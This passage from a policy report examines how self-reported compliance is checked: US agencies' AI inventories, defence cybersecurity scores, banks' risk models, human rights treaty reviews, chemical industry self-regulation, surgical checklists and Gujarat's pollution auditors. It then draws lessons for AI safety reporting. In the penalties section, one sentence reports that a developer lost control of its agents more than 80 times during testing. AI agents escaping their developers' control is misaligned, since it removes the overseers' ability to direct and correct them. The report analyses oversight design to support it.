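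The nearest equivalent for AI is an audit of lists rather than scores. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, analysed the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five had given complete information on every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as failing to state whether a system was in development or already in operation. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

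These mistakes seem to come more from carelessness and confusion over definitions than from boasting. Inventories aren't scored, and an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny has more reason to omit a system than to invent one. Auditors can find empty fields by reading the inventory, but they have to search the agency itself to find omitted systems.

This makes the totals hard to interpret. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO reported that 11 agencies listed 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Agencies were adopting AI quickly, but some of the increase may have come from systems that officials had overlooked the year before.

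In its latest follow-up, in May 2026, GAO found that the Small Business Administration had issued none of the required inventories from 2021 through 2024 and had published its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. That inventory listed seven uses, which officials told GAO were in early development and "not close to full implementation". The agency may have had little to report in the earlier years, but it could have told the public so by publishing an inventory with no entries.

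### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

American defence contractors score themselves on 110 security requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a contractor's own assessment carries a confidence level of "Low", "because it is a self-generated score". Only government staff can carry out a "High" assessment, which includes reviewing the contractor's self-assessment.

LOGZONE, the contractor that settled with the Justice Department, had a self-rating 280 points above its outside score on a 313-point scale, but the two scores were more than two years apart and such a case is hardly typical. Systematic comparisons of contractors' own scores with government scores are not readily available, so nobody outside the department can say whether the average gap is five points or a hundred.

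The department decided that self-scores weren't enough. In its rule, the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), it acknowledged that it had so far relied on contractors' own statements, with government assessments only "in some instances". The certification programme was to start with self-assessments, and a second phase would have brought in independent assessors from 10 November 2026. Contractors would have hired these assessors themselves, an arrangement that experiments on auditors have since put in doubt.

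Four months before that date, the department suspended the second phase, though self-assessments and selected checks by government staff stay in force. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", which it said were driving innovative companies out of the market. The suspension memo, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026), also cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". Experts had said in May that the programme needed thousands of assessors and had around 100 (Host, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, 2026).

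SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100, over half of which supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the certificates. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. Illinois's audits of AI developers could face the same shortage when they begin in 2028, although they will cover a handful of companies instead of tens of thousands.

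Contractors themselves have become less sure of their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits from such doubts. The average self-score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. The survey took place in May, two months before the suspension, when contractors still expected an independent assessor by the end of the year. That expectation may have made them check their own answers more carefully. If so, the fall in confidence was a benefit of the inspections and may not outlast their suspension.

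### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banking offers a check that doesn't depend on an assessor's opinion, because borrowers eventually either repay or default. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Since the international Basel II rules came into force, regulators have allowed many large banks to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate saves the bank money because it reduces the amount of capital the bank needs, and capital is expensive.

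*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied loans in Germany, where banks moved to their own risk models in stages from 2007. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks predicted. The financial crisis struck soon after the change, so even models built in good faith might have been too optimistic. But banks that stood to gain more from low estimates understated the risk by more. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new system while reporting lower risk for those loans to the regulator, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed their estimates.

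The interest rate is like a second self-assessment in which a bank loses money if it understates the risk. When the rate disagrees with the risk the bank reported, misunderstanding becomes a much weaker explanation, because the bank evidently had the better information and used it to set the rate. The health studies have no comparable check. A ministry's private budget requests might provide one, if the ministry called a system broken in those requests but scored it as working in its self-assessment.

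In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos eliminated differences between borrowers by comparing several banks' risk estimates for the same borrower at the same time. They used American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together. Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain from low estimates, reported lower risks than their partners did. The pattern also held within a single bank as its capital changed, so one bank's unusual model is unlikely to explain it. Because Plosser and Santos compared banks with each other, their method would miss any bias that all the banks shared. The German comparison with actual defaults can reveal a shared bias, but only years after the bank has made the loan.

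## What happens when self-reporting is repeated for years

Countries scored their own epidemic preparedness higher than outside evaluators did, but the gap narrowed as the World Health Organization repeated the exercise. The reports became more accurate, but this doesn't show that reporting made countries better prepared, because a ministry can learn to describe a weak laboratory accurately without improving it.

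Repetition could improve self-reporting or make it worse. Officials who have to answer the same questions every few years may start to collect data, notice the gaps and get tired of explaining them. They may also resubmit the previous form with new dates. No questionnaire on AI has run long enough to show which is more common; the Hiroshima framework, for example, has had only two rounds. Human rights treaties, the chemical industry, American pollution control and operating theatres all have much longer records of self-reporting.

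### The Convention against Torture

States that join the UN Convention against Torture must report within a year on how they carry it out, and then at least every four years. Officials usually travel to Geneva to discuss the report with a committee of independent experts, in two or three sessions of three hours each. The experts compare the government's account with those of campaigners and UN investigators and ask about the discrepancies. They publish recommendations, which most lawyers regard as non-binding. These reports get much more attention than a state's report to UNESCO, so any benefit may come from the questioning as much as from writing the report.

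In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) tested whether repeated self-reporting reduces abuse. They followed 154 member states from 1988 to 2014, of which 53 had completed at least three rounds of report and review. They measured later conduct with a score that covers torture and related abuses, such as killings by the state, disappearances and arbitrary detention. The score adjusts for human rights monitors becoming stricter over time. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

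Richer and more committed states report more often, so directly comparing states that report with states that don't would be misleading. Creamer and Simmons estimated each state's chance of undergoing a review in each year, based on its wealth, population, institutions, past abuses and reporting history, and on how many of its neighbours reported. They then gave more weight to states whose actual outcome had been less likely. In a simplified version of the method, a reviewed state that had an 80% chance of review counts as 1.25 states (1/0.8), while one that had a 20% chance counts as five (1/0.2). After this weighting, the reviewed states should resemble the others on every factor in the model.

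A single review made little difference, raising a state's score two years later by 0.150. That effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and in other versions of the model it was indistinguishable. The number of past reviews mattered more. A state that had gone through one additional round scored 0.235 higher on average, a statistically significant difference. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the military and police leadership of authoritarian officers.

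Creamer and Simmons describe the improvement as modest, but it seems surprisingly large for a review that consists of a document and a few hours of questions. If one more review improves the score almost as much as a purge of the police, either the reviews lead to much bigger changes within the country or the estimate partly reflects something else. The score also combines several kinds of abuse, so a state could improve its score by ending disappearances while its police kept beating suspects.

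### More candid reports

In *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2020) read every state report under four treaties, which cover torture, civil and political rights, discrimination against women, and the rights of the child. The reports dated from 1977 to 2014. A report got a high quality score if the government admitted shortcomings and described specific measures to deal with them. Creamer and Simmons also scored how fully each report responded to the committee's previous recommendations, and recorded whether it included statistics on the rights in question.

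On average, the reports became more candid and more responsive, but in recent years candour stopped rising under the treaties on children's rights and on civil and political rights. In 1990, fewer than 10% of the reports on civil and political rights contained relevant statistics. The share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005 and then fluctuated.

The committees probably deserve some of the credit for governments' greater responsiveness, because they changed the reporting form. Under a simplified procedure, a committee can send a government a list of specific issues in advance, and the government's replies count as its report. A government finds it harder to ignore an earlier recommendation on prison overcrowding when the committee asks about it directly.

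The quality score measures how willing a government is to admit faults, not whether its report is true. A government could admit a minor failing to look honest about a serious one. Creamer and Simmons also could not check whether the governments' statistics were accurate. Still, a figure for deaths in custody gives a prison charity a specific claim to dispute, which a promise to respect human dignity does not.

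### How a report might change conduct

Creamer and Simmons propose four ways that reporting could lead to better treatment of people. One is dialogue with the experts, who may gradually persuade officials to accept the treaty's standards as their own. The researchers read records of the experts' meetings with five Latin American governments to see whether the experts spoke in ways likely to persuade. In the early years the experts were often deferential. Some became confrontational in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but by the 2010s most of the discussion was technical. For example, one expert told Colombia that it should deal urgently with its large number of pretrial detainees, and suggested electronic bracelets and community service as alternatives to detention.

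This exchange also shows the next route, learning. Officials may want to reduce abuse but not know how, and the experts have seen what other countries tried. The officials who hear the advice can use it only if they work on the problem at home, so Creamer and Simmons examined who attended. Latin American governments typically sent more than a dozen people, often including officials from the ministries concerned and sometimes judges, senators or police chiefs. But Jasper Krommendijk interviewed officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland and concluded that they were generally unwilling to learn much from the process. Officials in rich democracies may think they already know how to protect human rights.

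Publicity gives governments a reason to act even if nobody in the delegation has learned anything. In Latin America, newspaper coverage of the reviews on torture and women's rights peaked in the year of the review and was still higher the following year than before the review. Many of the articles criticised the government. Civil society groups also submit "shadow reports", which supplement or contradict the official account. Between 2007 and 2014, the torture committee typically received more than five for every state report. After Ecuador's 2009 report, a local foundation for victims of violence contradicted the government's account by describing ill-treatment in detention, and the committee repeated the concern in its conclusions.

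The last route is through the courts. After 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Honduras to change its law on unlawful association, as three treaty committees had recommended. Unlike the committees' recommendations, the court's order was binding.

These examples show that each route exists, but not how much of the improvement it explains. Creamer and Simmons say they don't test the routes as causes. They also chose Latin America partly because its press and civil society are relatively free. They expect less improvement in stable autocracies, where the danger of repression outweighs the benefits of mobilising.

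### Late and empty reports

Many states don't report on time. At the end of 2017, 38% of the torture convention's 162 members were behind. Of these, 25 had never submitted their first report, with Somalia's 26 years late, and the other 37 had at least one later report overdue. The convention's committee has started to review some states without a report, which at least prevents a government from avoiding scrutiny by not reporting.

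Reports that arrive on time can also be worthless. Creamer and Simmons found that autocracies were about as likely to report as democracies, but their reports often whitewashed their records. New democracies reported much less often, but their reports were exceptionally good. The researchers suspect that these governments wait until they are ready for the political consequences of an honest account. If so, the number of reports a treaty receives is a poor measure of how well it works, because a government that hasn't reported may be taking the task seriously.

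The committees have their own weaknesses. Their members are unpaid, and by 2000 almost half of them had been government employees. Some committees have taken more than a year to respond to a report, and the children's rights committee stopped following up its urgent recommendations because it lacked resources. Critics also warn of "regulatory ritualism", in which officials follow the reporting procedure carefully but lose sight of the people it should protect. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter", a common view among observers.

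Creamer and Simmons reply that if fatigue or ritual had taken over, reports would get worse over time, whereas their quality rises as a state submits more of them. States that belong to more human rights treaties, and so have more reports to write, are also more likely to report. These findings are good evidence against fatigue but weaker evidence against ritual, since officials with long practice may just have learned what a candid report looks like. Only evidence on states' later conduct can show whether that is the case.

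An uninformative first report can also lead to improvement. A 2010 US law required companies to disclose each year whether they had bought certain minerals from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. In the early reports, companies typically wrote that they couldn't tell who controlled the mines. Some then started to trace their supplies, and auditors learned to certify sources as free of conflict. Having to admit publicly that they didn't know may have given some companies a reason to find out.

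### Why cause is hard to establish

States choose whether to join a treaty, whether to report and how frankly, and any of these choices may depend on how they already intend to behave. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* argues that researchers should therefore analyse joining and complying together. A government that expects its courts to enforce the torture convention may join only if it intends to comply.

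The bias can also favor states that do not intend to comply. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) suggests that some dictatorships sign the convention and then deliberately break it to show opponents how far they will go to stay in power. Members may therefore include both the states most willing to comply and some of the least willing.

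Creamer and Simmons avoid part of this problem by comparing members only with other members, but they still have to account for the choice to report. According to their earlier article, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), this choice depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do, and on a government's commitment to human rights and the capacity of its institutions. A capable government with a human rights commission can more easily both produce a report and train its police.

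Member states that had never reported started with better human rights scores than those that went on to report, but the reporting states later overtook them. This doesn't fit a simple pattern in which well-behaved states report and others don't. All groups improved, however, so some of the progress would probably have happened without reporting.

A change of government is harder to rule out. A new justice minister might decide to end beatings in police stations, retrain the police and, with progress to report, send Geneva the report that is six years overdue. Abuse would fall after the review, but the minister's decision would have caused both the review and the fall. Creamer and Simmons adjust for transitions to democracy but can't observe a minister's intentions. They calculated that an unexplained advantage of 0.1 for the reviewed states, less than half the estimated effect, would be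 enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

The best available evidence therefore supports a cumulative benefit from reporting and review, but a moderate unmeasured difference between the states could explain much of the apparent benefit. Inviting randomly chosen states to report earlier than others would give a clearer answer, though governments would be unlikely to agree.

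### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies also reported on themselves every year, but at first without experts, shadow reports or public hearings. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

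According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the programme required every member of the association to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and their chief executives signed the results, which did not have to be verified by anyone outside. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but had never expelled one for that reason.

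The codes required activities rather than results. The code on pollution, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Its chief executive could honestly have signed the form every year while the factory's emissions stayed the same.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They also calculated each plant's expected emissions from its size and its part of the industry, so that they could tell a badly run plant from a large one.

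The companies that joined were on average larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than expected for their size and products. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, so they are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but none of their analyses showed members improving faster.

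The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members of Responsible Care could truthfully have reported great progress under the programme. Only a comparison with companies outside it showed that the progress didn't depend on membership.

The result has other possible explanations. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, mainly because of non-members, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, it may have led those companies to improve instead of its members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The EPA's data are self-reported too, although the law requires the reports.

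King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed up the industry's own inspectors. The industry body twice passed its findings on a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not fully explain the difference between the two programs.

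### What certification added

The chemical industry later added outside checks. In 2002 its representatives answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with "third-party verification", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 companies in Responsible Care had to be certified by an outside body, as Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) note in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

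Certification had no statistically significant average effect on the probability or severity of accidents in a study of 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies from 1996 to 2010. The study, Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years to remove industry-wide trends. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result doesn't support the idea that adding a certificate is enough.

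The certifiers may have examined the wrong thing. A certified management system shows that a company has procedures for preventing leaks, but a leak may depend on whether a tired operator follows them. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He adds that pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation can discipline members. If he is right, certification helps mainly when somebody is ready to act on a bad result.

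### Companies that promised the EPA to police themselves

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Companies that use this policy also commit to looking for further violations. Unlike a member of Responsible Care, a company using the policy must first admit that it broke the law, and government inspectors may still visit.

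In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promise to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it.

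The two findings about regulators are compatible because frequent inspections and a direct threat work differently. A company that signs up because a regulator has threatened it may want only to make the threat go away, and signing does that. Regular inspections continue after it signs, so the company has to keep its promise to avoid trouble. The finding about plants with poor records is discouraging, because the public would gain most from effective self-policing there.

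In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from these companies, which the improvement seemed to justify. But the improvement may reflect selection, since a manager who volunteers a violation may already have decided to clean up. If regulators withdrew too far, they would also remove the surveillance that the earlier study linked to companies keeping their promises.

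### The surgical safety checklist

Surgical teams use a self-report many times a day. The World Health Organization's 2008 surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges and instruments, and a nurse or doctor ticks each one.

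*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports early results from introducing the checklist at hospitals in eight cities around the world. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, however, and the staff knew that researchers were watching.

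Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

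This doesn't prove the checklist failed. Three months may be too short for a team to change its habits, and Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die than those in the first study. The uncertainty range also included a fall in deaths of up to a fifth. But the hospitals' nearly perfect compliance figures did not mean that Ontario had repeated the early success.

In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues observed 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that every team had completed the checks before the first cut. No team completed all of them. In *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room* (2015), Russ, Rout and colleagues observed teams at five English hospitals. On average, the teams went through about two-thirds of the items. At least one team member was absent in more than 40%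 of cases, and the team didn't stop and concentrate in more than 70%.

A ticked box is poor evidence that staff used the checklist, but the checklist itself can work. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the departments still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Because the order was random, this improvement is much harder to attribute to better hospitals having chosen the checklist.

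### When repetition seems to help

Repeating a self-assessment doesn't by itself improve performance in any of these cases. Chemical companies signed theirs for years without outperforming non-members, and surgical teams ticked boxes for checks they had skipped. Results are more encouraging where someone with independent information can contradict the respondent, and the respondent expects to meet that person again. The torture committee reads shadow reports and returns to its old recommendations four years later, and EPA inspectors can visit a plant after the company running it has promised to police itself.

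It is less clear whether penalties matter. The torture committee can't fine anyone, and the American plants that signed up under an explicit threat kept their promises less often. But those plants were also subject to a law with real penalties, and King and Lenox blamed Responsible Care's disappointing results on its lack of sanctions. Certification doesn't fit the pattern well, because outsiders checked the chemical companies after 2005 and accidents didn't measurably decline.

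This pattern appears across four very different fields, but it is not a tested law. The studies measure different outcomes, and none of them randomly assigned states to torture reviews or companies to Responsible Care. The Norwegian trial is the only strong experiment among them, and it tested the use of a checklist rather than the reporting of that use.

The UN Committee against Torture's four-year follow-up review may be the hardest feature to copy for AI. The committee can hold a state to its last answer because the treaty has not changed in the meantime. AI developers rewrite their safety frameworks between reports, and even outside graders change their questions, so an outsider following up on last year's answer may find that the question is no longer asked.

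## Incentives to report honestly: theory and field experiments

It is hard to tell from the long-running reporting schemes how much penalties matter. Economists have instead worked out what a respondent would do if it cared only about costs and benefits. Few ministries or companies are purely self-interested, but the calculation gives some idea of how far an oversight scheme relies on their conscience.

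### When a lie pays

A respondent of this kind lies if the gain is greater than the chance of detection times the penalty, or G > p × F. Suppose a developer discovers shortly before a launch that its new model has failed a test required by its safety framework. Reporting the failure would delay the launch by a month and cost $5 million in profit. If the developer reports a pass instead, there is a 10% chance that the authorities find out and fine it $1 million, California's maximum for one violation. The expected fine is $100,000, so lying gains the developer $4.9 million on average. Even if detection were certain, the developer would gain $4 million by lying.

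With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make this lie unprofitable. The authorities could also impose the month's delay on any developer they catch, so that it loses the $5 million gain as well as paying the fine. Even then, with a $1 million fine, lying would still be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above five in six.

A developer that lies usually risks more than the fine. Customers may leave, employees may resign, and a single lie may violate several provisions. A developer with a valuable reputation could have far more than $1 million at stake. But nearly all of these losses depend on someone discovering the lie, so a state without inspectors weakens the other deterrents as well as the fine.

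An official who wrongly ticks "Yes / Implemented" may get a better headline and an easier conversation with the minister, at very little risk. Most of a ministry's gains and losses are of this kind, rather than fines or profits. A government courting investors has a reason to overstate its capacity to manage AI, while one applying for aid may do better by understating it. An outside assessor who checks only for overstatement would miss false answers that understate capacity.

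### A discount for confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option for violators to turn themselves in. Under their scheme, a company that confesses pays roughly what it would have expected to pay by keeping quiet, while a company that inspectors catch pays the full fine.

A hypothetical regulator oversees 100 companies, 40 of which are breaking a rule. Its inspectors visit ten companies a year at random, and the fine is $1 million. Keeping quiet costs a violator $100,000 on average, so if the regulator reduces the fine to $95,000 for companies that confess, all 40 should do so. The regulator then learns of 40 violations instead of about four. It also needs only six visits instead of ten, because it has to maintain the 10% inspection rate only among the 60 companies that didn't confess.

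The discount hardly affects deterrence. A company considering breaking the rule now expects to pay $95,000 instead of $100,000. If breaking the rule would save it $80,000, it would still lose money by doing so, and if it would save $150,000, the company would have broken the rule under either system. Kaplow and Shavell also count it as an advantage that people who confess face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. A regulator that hears about a leak early also has a better chance of stopping it.

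The Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. However, the discount applies only to the fine, and a confession may cost a company much more than that. Suppose customers would take away $2 million of business if they learned of the violation. Confessing then costs $2 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine. Keeping quiet carries a 10% chance of losing $3 million (the $1 million fine plus the lost business), for an expected cost of $300,000. No discount on the fine would make confessing cheaper unless the chance of detection rose above two-thirds.

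One remedy is to keep self-reported failures confidential. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law, so a developer can report an incident without alarming its customers, although the public learns less.

The savings on inspections matter less for AI than for factories, because there are so few large developers that a state could inspect them all every year if it could hire enough qualified people. But a confession scheme would still need a believable chance of catching developers who stay silent. If that chance is only 1% and the fine is $1 million, staying silent costs $10,000 on average, so the regulator can't charge more than that for a confession. Developers might then report violations, but a $10,000 charge would hardly deter them from breaking the rule.

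### What readers can infer from silence

Even without fines, readers can sometimes put pressure on a company by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why this can work in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers have taken the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each may publish its score or keep it secret, but can't lie about it, because customers can check any published score.

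Suppose five developers have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every developer has the average score of 50. The developers with 90 and 70 would look better if customers knew their real scores, so they publish. The average among the three silent developers is now 30, which gives the one with 50 a reason to publish too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and customers can infer that it has the lowest score.

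This reasoning fails if customers can't check the scores. The developer with 10 can then claim 90, and customers who realise this will ignore all such claims. The developer that scored 90 gets no more credit than its rivals, and has less reason to spend money on testing. Many statements in safety reports can't be checked either. A developer may write that its security is strong or its safeguards are sufficient, and readers can't tell whether a careless rival could have written the same sentence.

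Readers also have to know that the company has a result to hide. Suppose there are five more developers that never took the test but would have averaged 50. If they are silent alongside the developers with 30 and 10, the silent group's average is about 41, so the developer with 30 is now better off staying silent. Over half of the safety entries in Staufer and colleagues' index of AI agents are blank, and readers likewise can't tell which of those developers have results to hide.

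If AI developers had a duty to run a particular test, they could no longer leave a question about it unanswered on the grounds that they hadn't run it. An unanswered question could then only mean that the result was bad or that the developer had broken the rule. Unanswered questions from governments are harder to interpret. When a government doesn't answer a question about its courts, an overworked official may have failed to find the figure, so a reader who assumed the worst would often be wrong.

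### How penalties can make reports less useful

A much larger fine makes lying more expensive, but it also affects honest developers, because courts and regulators make mistakes. Suppose a developer has measured how often its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It can publish the exact figure, or it can write that it "tested extensively and considers the risk acceptable". If it publishes the figure, there is a 5% chance that a later test gives a different one and a court wrongly decides that the first was misleading. With a fine of $1 million, publishing the figure has an expected cost of $50,000. With a fine of $100 million, the expected cost rises to $5 million, while that of the vague sentence stays close to zero. The company's lawyers will prefer the vague sentence, and outsiders will not learn the figure they most need.

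Regulators have good reason to raise the chance of detection before raising the fine, because larger fines also increase the risk to honest developers. A $50 million fine with a 10% chance of detection costs a liar $5 million on average, the same as a $10 million fine with a 50% chance. But an honest developer with a 5% risk of a wrongful fine faces an expected cost of $2.5 million under the larger fine and $500,000 under the smaller one. This comparison assumes that closer inspection doesn't lead to more wrongful findings, which seems reasonable if the inspectors are competent. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also protects honest developers, though dishonest ones can try to claim it in court.

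A penalty can also discourage people from looking for problems. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he is now suing the company. Another developer might conclude that it would be safer in court if it didn't count such incidents. This is particularly damaging when reports are meant for learning, because the failures a company would least like to see in a lawsuit are often the ones other developers could learn most from.

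A regulator can be strict without discouraging companies from reporting failures if it punishes concealment and missing tests harshly but treats disclosed failures leniently. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, a company's incentive to confess depends on how far the expected penalty for staying silent exceeds the penalty for confessing. Raising the fine for hidden failures therefore encourages confession, while raising the fine for confessed ones discourages it. However, some disclosed failures are bad enough to deserve punishment, and a regulator can hardly promise to overlook them.

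### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors, like the companies they check, can be tempted to misreport. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract by giving an honest but unflattering report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

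Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's environmental regulator. An auditor visits in each of three seasons and measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water. The written rules were strict. Auditors couldn't work for the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

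The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system over two years:

- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
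- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the plants still under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

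Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. But even under the new rules, auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

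Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator acted harshly mainly against extreme violations. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. When the excess was less than half the limit, it did so in under 10%. More honest audits thus changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. The size of the effect is less certain, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings are capped.

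Since the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it began everywhere at once. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If the plant still chose the auditor, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still get more work. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The system ran for only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

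Illinois's planned audits of AI developers resemble the old system in Gujarat, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A state could instead collect the same fees into a fund and assign the auditors itself. It would also have to give auditors enough time and money, because rushed auditors, like underpaid ones, have to leave out measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, ran out of time to finish testing OpenAI's Astra as an agent.

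The small number of AI developers makes other parts of the Gujarat experiment harder to copy. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so the researchers could compare each firm's readings with many repeat measurements. An evaluator that examines two AI developers a year would produce too little data for a meaningful accuracy score. Random assignment could also give a company's secrets to an evaluator working for a rival, and each new evaluator would need months to learn how the company operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client is expensive. Auditors in a small market may each have more of a reputation to protect, but the researchers warn that this hasn't reliably kept reports honest in the United States.

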